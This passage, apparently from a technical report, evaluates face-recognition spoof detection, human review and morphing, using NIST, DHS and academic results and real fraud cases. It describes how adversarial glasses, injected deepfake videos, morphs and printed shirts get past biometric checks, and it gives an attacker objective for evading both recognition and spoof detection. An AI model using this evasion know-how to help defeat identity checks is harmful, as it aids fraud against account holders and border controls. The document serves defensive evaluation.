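At a border gate with spoof detection, a traveller wearing adversarial glasses has to get past both the spoof check and the recognition model. In the laboratory trials of glasses, patches and paint, the attacks targeted only the recognition model. Government agencies and testing laboratories measure spoof detection separately, often with printed photographs, screens and masks.

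### Missed attacks and rejected users

A spoof detector typically gives each image a score, which is higher the more the image resembles an attack, and flags the image if the score reaches a threshold T. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing such detectors, defines two error rates:

APCER(T) = attacks scoring below T / all attacks

BPCER(T) = genuine presentations scoring T or more / all genuine presentations

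The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it rejects. Lowering the detector's threshold T catches more attacks but rejects more genuine users.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), NIST's evaluation of spoof detection software, reports how often each algorithm misses attacks and how often it rejects genuine images. On one undisclosed type of impersonation attack, an algorithm from the company ID R&D missed 10% of attacks at a threshold that rejected 1% of genuine images. At a stricter threshold that missed 1% of attacks, it rejected 8.2% of genuine images.

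Suppose these rates apply at a set of gates used each day by 10,000 genuine travellers and ten attackers. At the first threshold, one attacker gets past the detector each day, and staff check 100 genuine travellers. At the stricter one, an attacker gets past about once every ten days, but staff check 820 genuine travellers a day. Each additional attacker caught requires 800 extra checks. Ngan and colleagues expect border gate operators to favour the first kind of setting and banks to favour the second.

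### NIST's results from 2023

NIST tested 82 prototype algorithms that 45 developers submitted in January and February 2023. The algorithms were passive, meaning that they analysed finished images without asking the user to blink or turn their head. NIST ran them on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones, all from ordinary colour cameras. All 82 algorithms were designed to detect impersonation, and 27 were also designed to detect evasion, NIST's word for dodging.

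The test included nine types of attack. NIST named the three that software from several developers detected well: photographs on paper or a tablet, silicone masks covering the whole head, and protective face masks. It did not describe the other six, to discourage developers from tuning their software to them.

The table shows the share of attacks missed at a threshold that rejects 1% of genuine images. "Best" is the lowest rate for any single algorithm, and "combined" is the rate when NIST added the scores of four algorithms together. The four algorithms were different for each task.

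| Attack type | Impersonation, best | Impersonation, combined | Evasion, best | Evasion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or tablet | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| The same, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| Silicone mask | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Protective face mask | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| Type 1 | 7% | 0.4% | 13% | 6.2% |
| Type 2 | not tested | not tested | 12% | 1% |
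| Type 4 | 13% | 10% | 62% | 26% |
| Type 5 | not tested | not tested | 0% | 4% |
| Type 7 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Type 9 | not tested | not tested | 5.2% | 0.3% |

The algorithm with the "best" rate differs from row to row. In the evasion task, an algorithm from Kakao Brain detected every type 5 attack but missed 57% of silicone masks. According to NIST, some developers' software could catch two or three types of attack, but none caught them all.

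Type 4 was the hardest to detect. The best impersonation detector had to reject 20% of genuine images to miss only 1% of these attacks. Since NIST has not said what type 4 is, outsiders cannot judge how closely it resembles an adversarial pattern.

Evasion was generally harder to detect than impersonation, even with the same images. Some of the gap may come from the number of entries, since 82 algorithms were entered for impersonation and only 27 for evasion, and the best of a larger group will usually do better. But individual algorithms also did worse on evasion. One from Cyberlink missed 1% of silicone masks in the impersonation task and 60% in the evasion task. Ngan and colleagues suggest that developers may have designed the two functions for different kinds of attack.

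The 60% error rate depends heavily on the threshold. If an operator rejected 4.1% of genuine images instead of 1%, the same Cyberlink algorithm would miss only 1% of the masks. A single error rate can therefore make a detector look almost useless even though a modest change of threshold would make it effective.

Two algorithms from another developer flagged all 1,209 images of protective face masks, including some made of patterned fabric. Such software would probably also flag a mask printed with an adversarial pattern, whatever the pattern did to the recognition model. That would be useful at a casino door or in a visa office, but on a street where people wear masks for ordinary reasons, the software would produce too many alerts to be much help.

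### Clues outside the face and the gain from combining detectors

In NIST's ordinary photograph attacks, the edges of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands were usually visible. When NIST zoomed in to hide both, error rates rose across all the algorithms. An algorithm from Alice Biometrics detected every photograph in the first test but was not among the ten best in the second. Some detectors apparently relied on these cues, which are absent when a person wears an adversarial patch on their own forehead.

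Combining four algorithms reduced the miss rate for type 1 impersonation from 7% to 0.4%, which suggests that the algorithms tended to err on different images. For zoomed-in photographs in the evasion task, however, the combination missed 15% of attacks, compared with 6% for the best single algorithm. Ngan and colleagues chose the four from the top performers on these same images, so the gain on new attacks may be smaller. Running the four impersonation algorithms one after another would also be slow, taking about 11 seconds per image at the median times NIST measured.

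Using video instead of still images improved detection for some algorithms and worsened it for others. Kakao Brain's algorithm missed 11% of evasion attacks in still images and 4% in videos of the same events, while one from Aware missed 68% in stills and 81% in videos. So a gate that records a few seconds of video would not necessarily detect more attacks than one that takes a photograph.

### Homeland Security's tests with phones

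The Science and Technology Directorate of the US Department of Homeland Security tests commercial systems for remote identity validation, in which a person opens an account by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. Some systems are passive, like those in NIST's evaluation, and others are active, meaning the user has to do something, such as move their head.

The first of these tests covered six active and 15 passive systems, with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system missed 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, but the median miss rate was 2%. The median active system accepted 85% of genuine users, and the error rate was 20% for people aged 46 and over and 9% for younger adults. The median passive system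 accepted all genuine users.

A later test, the department's 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, set target error rates for six active and 12 passive systems. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of the passive systems rejected few enough genuine users to meet the minimum standard, but only one met the standard for detecting attacks. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly more than the 5% allowed.

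Cheaper attacks were sometimes harder to detect than expensive ones. The rally grouped attacks into classes A, B and C, with class C the most expensive to prepare. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports Aware's claim that its passive system blocked every class C attack. But Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the standard for detecting attacks, so Aware's must have missed too many of the cheaper ones. A detector's success against elaborate masks is therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect a printed pattern.

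Lighting and the phone can matter as much as the choice of product. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), written partly by the department's staff, tested nine commercial passive systems on selfies of 634 volunteers. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. The researchers took each system's worst result on three phones and counted how many systems kept rejections below 3%.

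| Conditions | Systems below 3% |
|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff guiding the user | 7 of 9 |
| Office lighting, with the phone taking the picture automatically | 4 of 9 |
| Very dim light, with staff guiding the user | 1 of 9 |

One system rejected no genuine users in office lighting. In dim light it rejected 66% of genuine users on an iPhone 14, 38% on a Google Pixel 7 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22.

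Howard and colleagues did not present any attacks, so their study cannot show whether dim light also makes attacks easier or harder to detect. But if a bank's detector turns away a large share of its customers in dim evening light, the bank may loosen the threshold, and more attacks would then get through than the laboratory result suggests.

### A face on a T-shirt

A new kind of artefact can defeat detectors that did well on older ones. In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) studied impersonation with T-shirts printed with another person's face. The prints are ordinary pictures of the target with no adversarial pattern. The researchers used 100 shirts with computer-generated faces. Eight people wore them in eight poses or situations, with at least two wearers for each shirt, which produced 1,608 attack images.

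Three open-source face detectors found the printed face in more than 99% of cases on average. They usually found the wearer's real face as well, which a system might then compare with the passport. Covering the real face with the hands reduced its detection rate to 8%, but a face mask reduced it only to 97%. The attack therefore works best when the wearer hides his face, which an officer supervising the gates could easily notice.

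If the system processes the printed face, it will probably accept it. In earlier tests of two recognition systems, about 99% of the shirts matched when the attacker knew the reference photograph. Other artefacts match less reliably. Ibsen and colleagues cite a study of custom silicone masks in which two commercial systems accepted at most 28% of attacks at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, and none at 0.01%. A strict similarity threshold can therefore stop an attack that spoof detection misses.

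*Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022), the earlier paper on the same shirts, found that some detectors trained on popular collections of attack images did not generalise to the shirts. The best of five methods missed about 12.5% of attacks at the threshold where it rejected the same share of genuine users.

Those methods mostly analysed the cropped face, which leaves out its position on the wearer's chest. Ibsen and colleagues' new detector uses the whole picture. One program draws a box around each face and another draws a box around each person. The detector then measures the vertical distance from the top of the highest person box to the top of the lowest face box, and reports an attack if the normalised distance exceeds a threshold. For example, if the person's box starts 60 pixels from the top of the picture, his own face might start at 75 pixels, a difference of 15, while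 a face on his shirt might start at 400, a difference of 340.

This rule separated all the attacks from 152 genuine presentations by 19 people. However, the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on those same images, and everyone stood in front of a plain white wall. The method also assumes that only one person is in view, which is realistic inside an enclosed border gate but not on a street.

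The position check works because a face printed on a shirt is in the wrong place. Ibsen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might hold the printed face in front of his own, and suggest adding a conventional detector for such cases. Adversarial glasses, forehead patches and face paint would pass the position check, since the wearer's face is where it should be.

### What an ISO 30107 test result covers

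Companies often advertise that their products have passed ISO/IEC 30107 testing. The standard defines attacks and error rates and sets requirements for evaluations, but the laboratory chooses which artefacts to present. The result applies to those artefacts and to the product version it tested.

iBeta's *RealSense PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026) describes the lowest of the testing laboratory's three levels. Testers used simple, readily available methods to make copies of the faces of cooperative people, who supplied good photographs and videos. They had eight hours for each type of artefact, in which to make up to 150 attack presentations and 50 genuine ones. iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) describes the next level, which allows more elaborate artefacts and 24 hours for each type.

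If a product misses none of 150 independent attacks with one type of artefact, its true miss rate for that type could still be as high as 2% at the 95% confidence level. If it rejects none of 50 genuine presentations, its true rejection rate could be almost 6%. Repeated presentations of the same mask are unlikely to be independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Both letters limit the tests to artefacts "of the genuine biometric", meaning copies of an enrolled person's face. Adversarial glasses are not a copy of anyone's face, and a dodging pattern isn't meant to resemble anyone. Passing either level is therefore no evidence either way about whether a product would flag such patterns, though a detector trained to notice printed paper might well react to printed glasses.

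The standard would allow a laboratory to test spoof detection against adversarial glasses, because its definition of a presentation attack is broad enough to cover them. The laboratory could present the glasses as another type of artefact and report the same two error rates. It would also have to report how often the glasses produced the intended match or non-match, because a pattern that passes spoof detection but has no effect on recognition is harmless.

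### Attackers who adapt to the detector

NIST used archived images, so nobody could have adjusted the attacks in response to the 82 algorithms. A real attacker may be able to do so. Let s be the score from a surrogate spoof detector, with higher values indicating an attack. An impersonator can then include both checks in one objective:

maximise E_{t∼T}[cos(f(t(x_adv)), f(r)) − λ s(t(x_adv))],

where f is the surrogate recognition model, r is the target's photograph, T represents the expected viewing conditions and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. If λ is 0, this is the ordinary impersonation attack. A larger λ favours patterns that look more natural to the detector, usually at the cost of some similarity to the target.

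The attacker's pattern now has to transfer to both an unseen recognition model and an unseen spoof detector. Combining several detectors, as NIST did, should make this harder. But a miss rate measured with fixed artefacts probably still underestimates how often detectors would miss an attacker who can try different artefacts and keep whichever works. The printed 3D meshes described earlier are one attempt to get past both checks.

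Depth and infrared sensors could change the results in either direction. NIST did not test these sensors, and the Darmstadt researchers recorded depth images but did not use them in their new detector. A depth sensor that catches flat photographs may be less useful against adversarial glasses or face paint, because the pattern is on a real head. Infrared might help more if it makes the ink or paint stand out from skin.

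Injection attacks need a different kind of test because the attacker presents nothing to the camera. A detector that looks for paper edges or screen texture will find neither in an injected photograph of a real face. The system instead has to establish that the image came from its own camera, and Ngan and colleagues warn that virtual cameras are not easy to distinguish from physical ones on personal devices. NIST left injection attacks out of its evaluation. The European standards body CEN published a separate specification for testing injection detection, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024.

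## Experiments on human reviewers

After the spoof check and the face comparison, a human operator may still accept the result, overrule it or question the traveller. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* (2018) notes that human operators oversee automated border systems and can override the systems' decisions. How much the operators help depends on what they can see and when the system refers cases to them.

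An attendant stands near the camera and sees the person and anything they are wearing. A reviewer sees only images, usually a camera picture beside one or more stored photographs, and decides in seconds or minutes. An examiner also works from images but compares them at length, sometimes over days or weeks, and may have to defend the conclusion in court.

### Review can stop a false match but cannot create an alert

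Reviewers look at the matches a system reports. If an impersonator gets a match in a fraction F of his attempts, and reviewers reject a fraction r of those matches, he gets through in F(1 − r) of his attempts. For example, if F is 0.2 and r is 0.7, review cuts his success rate from 20% to 6%.

A successful dodge on a street camera, as noted earlier, leaves nothing to review. Review can even help a wanted man, because reviewers sometimes dismiss correct alerts. If he dodges the camera with probability D, and reviewers wrongly dismiss a share w of correct alerts, he escapes with probability

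D + (1 − D)w.

With D at 0.5 and w at 0.2, adding a reviewer raises the wanted man's chance of evading detection from 0.5 to 0.6. The police may still want the reviewer, who protects innocent people from false alerts.

An impersonator gets a second chance at a border gate or staffed door where a failed match sends him to an officer. If his adversarial glasses fail and nobody has noticed them, he can take them off and show the officer the same passport. If the gate accepts him with probability a and the officer with probability b, he gets in with probability a + (1 − a)b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.14, this is about 0.23, and more than half of it comes from the officer.

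### Passport officers and live faces

The 14% in that example comes from *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), which tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office. In each trial, a student handed an officer a card with a code number. The officer typed in the number, and for ten seconds a laptop showed either the student's own photograph or another student's. The students didn't know which photograph would appear, so their behaviour could not give away the answer. The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones.

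The task was easier than real passport control in some ways. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each mismatched photograph from a small, varied group of students, whereas a real impostor can look for the passport of someone who resembles him. But the officers could not ask questions or inspect a document, as they can at a border.

In a second test, 27 officers and 38 students compared new photographs with older ones. Across both groups, people correctly judged 70.9% of the pairs that showed the same person and 89.4% of the pairs that showed different people. Officers took longer than students but were not significantly more accurate overall. Reviewers who made the same errors on watchlist alerts would dismiss 29% of the correct alerts. Pictures from street cameras are also often worse than those in this test.

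Officers with long service did no better than recent recruits. Some people made no errors, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%. White and colleagues suggest choosing staff for their ability, since the existing training did not seem to help and officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right.

### Reviewers with a list of eight faces

Reviewers who check candidate lists have a harder task, because the software has already picked out the strangers who look most like the person in question. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used commercial software to search more than a million Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, participants saw the eight closest faces and had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was absent. The researchers put an earlier photograph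 of the applicant in half of the lists.

Passport staff who checked such lists every day were right on 48.1% of them, untrained people on 47.6%, and seven specialist examiners on 69.1%. Someone who always answered "absent" would have scored 50% without catching any fraudulent applicants, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how many frauds a reviewer would find.

The examiners found the applicant more often than the other groups did because they chose a wrong face less often. They were just as likely as the others to answer "absent" when the applicant was on the list. Their expertise may therefore help more against false matches than against someone who evades recognition with a pattern that makes him look less like his old photograph.

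Natural ability can matter as much as specialist work. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), seven "super-recognisers", people exceptionally good at recognising faces, scored 76% on a candidate-list test, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. The gap between super-recognisers and examiners could be due to chance.

These tests probably overstate how many frauds reviewers catch at work, where frauds are rare. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. Staff in their study checked about 60 lists a day, so at that rate each would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. People tend to miss things they rarely see. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger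 in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when a tenth were. Adversarial attacks would presumably be rarer than ordinary passport fraud.

### Examiners, with and without an algorithm

The 18-second limit gave examiners little chance to use their usual methods. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave professionals three months to compare 20 pairs of photographs using their own tools. They chose pairs that were difficult for both people and older algorithms. Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person).

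The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Group or algorithm | AUC (median for groups) |
|---|---|
| 57 forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| 30 face reviewers | 0.87 |
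| 13 super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm from 2017 | 0.96 |

Examiners rarely made confident mistakes, giving a rating of +3 to 0.9% of pairs that showed different people. But every specialist group included at least one person who scored below the median student.

Phillips and colleagues then averaged each examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores, rescaled to the same range. The median AUC rose to 1.0, higher than when two examiners' ratings were combined. Averaging works best when the examiner and the algorithm make different mistakes, because an accurate score from one can then offset an error from the other.

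An adversarial attack could turn this averaging into a weakness, since it deliberately makes one of the two scores wrong. Suppose an examiner rates an impersonator's picture −2, but the pattern drives the algorithm's rescaled score to +3. The average is +0.5, which leans towards a match, although the examiner alone would have rejected it. The experiment used only ordinary photographs, so it cannot show how often this would happen.

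### How the system's answer influences the reviewer

The examiners in that study gave their ratings without seeing the algorithm's scores, whereas a reviewer who responds to an alert already knows that the system has found a match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated how similar two faces were. An earlier "same" or "different" decision influenced their ratings, and it made no difference whether the researchers attributed that decision to a computer or a person.

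Telling people to ignore an algorithm's label may not stop it from influencing them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes an early experiment with a made-up algorithm that labelled 60% of face pairs correctly and 20% incorrectly, and was undecided on the rest. Participants did worse when the label was wrong, even though the researchers had told them to disregard it. The 2025 study itself found that people rely on the system more when they have to hurry. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) reports that people get worse at spotting mismatches during a long session, which is a concern for anyone who watches alerts for a whole shift.

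Mueller and colleagues tested whether showing people the system's score instead of only its verdict helps. Londoners without special training judged 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 were mismatches. They judged each pair first unaided and then again with a real recognition system's answer. The system got every pair right, and the researchers told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

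Both groups improved by about the same amount, but nobody reached 100%, which they could have done by copying the system. The group that saw only the verdict was more biased towards answering "match", the error that lets an impostor through the gate. People who saw the score changed their minds less when it was close to the threshold. The researchers recruited the two groups one after the other rather than assigning people at random, so some of the difference between the groups could come from who was in them.

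A score could help a reviewer catch a weak impersonation attack. Mueller and colleagues rescaled the system's scores so that its threshold of 0.30 appeared as 0.50. On that scale, an impersonator who reached a cosine similarity of 0.33 would appear as 0.52, and the reviewer could see that the match was marginal, which the verdict alone would not show. A stronger attack that reached 0.67, the average for projected light on real faces when the attacker had the ArcFace model, would appear as 0.76 and would not look marginal.

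An artefact that covers part of the face may also make reviewers rely more on the system. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's decision influenced people more when the faces were masked. If adversarial glasses have a similar effect, reviewers would trust the algorithm more when the attack has caused it to err.

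### Can a pattern mislead human vision?

An attack computed on a machine might also mislead the person checking the machine's result. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used ten image classifiers to compute changes to pictures, after adding a layer to the classifiers that imitated how the eye blurs the edges of a scene. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

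In one condition, neither of the two answers offered was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane with a pattern that pushed classifiers towards "dog". They chose the answer the attack was designed to produce more often than chance. In another condition, one answer was correct, and people made more errors on the attacked pictures than on clean ones.

Any visible pattern makes a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested each picture with the pattern flipped upside down. The flipped pattern damages the picture about as much but no longer lines up with the object. People generally made more errors when the pattern was the right way up, although the result for spiders and snakes was only borderline. With cats and dogs, only 22 of 35 people did worse with the pattern the right way up than upside down.

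This is weak evidence that an attack could fool a border officer. The patterns changed pixel values by 32 or 40 on a scale of 0 to 255, enough for people to notice, and they generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. The passport officers in Sydney had ten seconds, roughly 150 times as long as the participants in this experiment. The task was also different, because participants identified animals, vegetables and other objects rather than deciding whether two similar faces belonged to the same man.

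### Visible attacks where nobody is watching

An attacker has little reason to hide an attack from people if no attendant is present. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build AdvColor, an attack that shines coloured light on a printed portrait so that a spoof detector accepts it as a live face. In the best arrangement, 96% of the photographs passed a research spoof detector and 88% passed the whole laboratory system. The rates were only 10.6% and 3.2% on two companies' spoof detectors, for which the researchers chose colours at random.

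They also asked 40 people who said they worked in the industry to judge different kinds of attack. Of these, 78% considered attacks with unrestricted, usually visible changes more harmful than faint pixel changes, and 98% considered them easier to carry out, although researchers often consider an attack more serious if people cannot see it. The respondents were most concerned about cheap equipment and attacks that an ordinary person could repeat many times.

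The researchers surveyed the opinions of people they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Respondents saw descriptions of the attacks and their reported success rates before answering, which may have favoured AdvColor, the researchers' own attack. Some reported percentages, such as 96%, can't come from 40 answers, so perhaps not everyone answered every question. The survey gives a plausible reason to take visible attacks seriously at unattended doors, but it does not measure how often a guard would notice one.

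None of the human experiments above tested trained staff on adversarial glasses or patches in a working system. Face-matching error rates don't measure how often staff would catch these attacks, because an officer may fail to recognise an impostor but still ask him to remove a strange pair of glasses. A useful trial would send people through a staffed gate wearing adversarial glasses, equally colourful glasses with no adversarial effect, or ordinary glasses. It would record whether staff stopped each person and whether they asked him to take the glasses off. Comparing the two colourful types would show whether staff were reacting to an unusual appearance or to the system's result.

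### Morphed passport photographs

A morphed photograph has to pass both a person and a machine. To make one, software lines up the facial landmarks in photographs of two people, shifts each face towards the average shape, and blends the pixel values:

x = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the aligned photographs and α sets how much each contributes. At α = 0.5, both contribute equally. One of the two applies for a passport with the blended picture. If the passport office accepts it, the document is genuine, and the other person can try to travel on it.

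A morph is meant to match two people, like the altered enrolment photograph described earlier, which had to match both an employee and an outsider. But a morph contains visible features of both faces, so the attacker doesn't need a surrogate model. In both attacks, the person arrives with a bare face, so an attendant has no strange object to notice.

The 14% error rate from Sydney is a poor guide to how often officers would accept a morph. The wrong photographs in that test showed a different person, whereas a morph contains part of the traveller's face and should be harder to reject.

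NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing evaluation with results last updated in January 2026, measures the two automatic checks separately. For face recognition, it reports the share of morphs that match both contributors at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. For morph detection, it reports the share of morphs that each algorithm misses when it wrongly flags 0.3% of genuine photographs. As with the stages of other attacks, multiplying the two rates does not reliably give the share of morphs that would pass both checks.

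Even a good detector would leave reviewers with mostly false alarms. Suppose a passport office receives 10,000 applications a day, one of them with a morphed photograph, and the detector catches three-quarters of morphs. At NIST's setting, it would flag about 30 genuine photographs and an average of 0.75 morphs a day, so about one flag in 41 would be correct. Reviewers would again be looking for something rare, and people miss the most mismatches when mismatches are rare.

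In August 2025 NIST published guidance on what organisations might do after software or a person flags a suspicious photograph. It has also begun testing "demorphing" algorithms, which try to recover the original faces from a blended photograph. As with altered staff photographs, a passport office can avoid much of the problem by taking applicants' photographs itself.

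## Incident reports and public demonstrations

Criminals have passed the face checks of tax offices and payment platforms, and courts have convicted several of them. Security companies, researchers and clothing designers have also demonstrated attacks on products in use. The evidence is uneven because prosecutors have to show roughly how a fraud worked, while a company that stages an attack can choose what to publish.

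### The Shanghai tax invoices

A tax fraud in Shanghai is the case most often cited as a real attack on face recognition. The most detailed English account is the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, which The Star (2021) reprinted. The article relies on a report in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph and a notice from prosecutors in the city's Hongkou district.

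Prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018. The group bought high-definition photographs and personal details on an online black market. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. One suspect described using a special phone whose camera did not start during the face check. The tax platform received the prepared video instead and accepted it, which allowed a shell company to issue false invoices.

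This was an injection attack using an ordinary likeness of the victim, with no adversarial pattern. The recognition model compared a face with a picture of the same face and, as far as the reports show, correctly found a match. The system failed to establish that a live person was in front of the camera. A stricter similarity threshold would probably have made little difference.

Later accounts reported the face value of the false invoices, 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), as the group's income. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* says the pair "allegedly netted" 500 million yuan. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, states that they collected $77 million. It also files the case under "Adversarial Example", although no adversarial attack took place.

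### MITRE's catalogue and later convictions

AVID took the case from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS records, adds that the attackers used customised versions of Android and a virtual camera app. PromptRiskDB's *Consumer Hardware* shows that ATLAS labels the case an "incident". ATLAS uses "exercise" for attacks that researchers staged.

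PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes an exercise closer to the attacks in the laboratory studies. MITRE's own team carried out a physical attack on a commercial face identification service, aiming to make it return a chosen wrong identity. The team also had to find valid accounts and run code through the service's programming interface, so the attack required ordinary hacking as well as a way to mislead the model.

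A newer ATLAS case study covers identity checks for remote account opening. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that a team at the biometrics company iProov used face-swapping software and a virtual camera to pass liveness checks in a test environment. PromptRiskDB describes the financial harm only as something the researchers could have caused. The attack is similar to the Shanghai fraud, but the team works for a company that sells protection against such attacks, and nobody lost money.

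Other criminals have used similar methods. In Nanjing, a man bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform, according to OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025). He stole 15,996 yuan and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) describes a network in Qingdao that made more than 50,000 moving face videos for registering false accounts and for scams. OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) reports that a university student in Changsha went to prison after using purchased face-forgery tools to help steal more than 50,000 yuan.

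These three accounts come from an incident monitor whose summaries are AI-generated, and the OECD does not present them as its official view. They are adequate evidence of the general method but weak evidence of technical details or exact sums.

A Hong Kong case has a better source, the anti-corruption agency that prosecuted it. ICAC's *Eight months’ jail for beating facial recognition system* (2025) describes a foreman who falsified workers' attendance records by altering the face images registered with a construction site's system. The fraud cost the contractor more than HK$250,000 in wages. The foreman could change the registered images himself, so he did not need a computed pattern like the one in Huang's attack on enrolment photographs.

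### Why criminals might not need a pattern

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers choose the method that achieves their goal with the fewest resources, which is rarely the kind of calculation that researchers study. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

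They then examined data from a working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues also object to how researchers measure the effort an attack takes. Many count the queries an attacker sends to the target, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any monetary cost.

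RAND, a US research institute, reached a similar conclusion about attacks meant to hide objects from military systems. It found that these attacks require a lot of knowledge about the target and that other techniques are often cheaper and more effective.

The face frauds fit this argument well. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes a Chinese case in which photographs matched to identity numbers sold for between 15 and 100 yuan each. In the Nanjing case, the thieves took an average of about 695 yuan per account. At the top price, that would have bought about seven photographs, although this ignores failed attempts.

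Besides its cost, an adversarial pattern for the recognition model would add little for an attacker who can inject a video of the victim's own face, because that video already gets a high similarity score. He may still need to defeat a check for injected video. A pattern would be more useful to someone who must appear in person with another person's passport, but none of these frauds happened at a staffed gate.

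Covering the face may be an easier way to avoid recognition than an adversarial attack. In *Article About Clothing To Specifically Defeat Facial Recognition*, a discussion opened by Napier (2017), John Honovich of the surveillance-testing company IPVM said that looking down or wearing a hat or sunglasses would be enough, and that criminals had known this for decades. Facial recognition systems have improved since then.

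Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested simple disguises more systematically in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*. Designers who ignored how the software worked came up with 120 ideas, and the team made rough versions of 50. Nineteen prevented recognition in the laboratory. The researchers developed these into seven disguises and tested them on people walking through a corridor, through a hall and up to an access gate. The open-source models they used already performed poorly in the corridor and hall, so an attacker there might not need a sophisticated disguise.

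Some opponents of surveillance physically attack cameras. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) covers the destruction of cameras made by Flock, a US company known for its licence-plate readers. Vandalism is a crime and attracts attention, but it works regardless of which model the camera runs.

An attacker can optimise an attack without computing gradients, so the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper can mislead if taken literally. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best. A search without gradients also produced the greyscale forehead patch described earlier. Even if no criminal has ever computed a gradient, some may have improved their artefacts by trial and error. At the end of their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether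 real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### Phones unlocked with printed glasses

In January 2021, RealAI, a Chinese team that grew out of Tsinghua University, reported unlocking 19 Android phones with a pair of glasses. Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, explains that an algorithm used a photograph of the phone's owner to generate a pattern for the eye region, which the team printed and attached to the glasses. The team also reported getting into a dozen apps.

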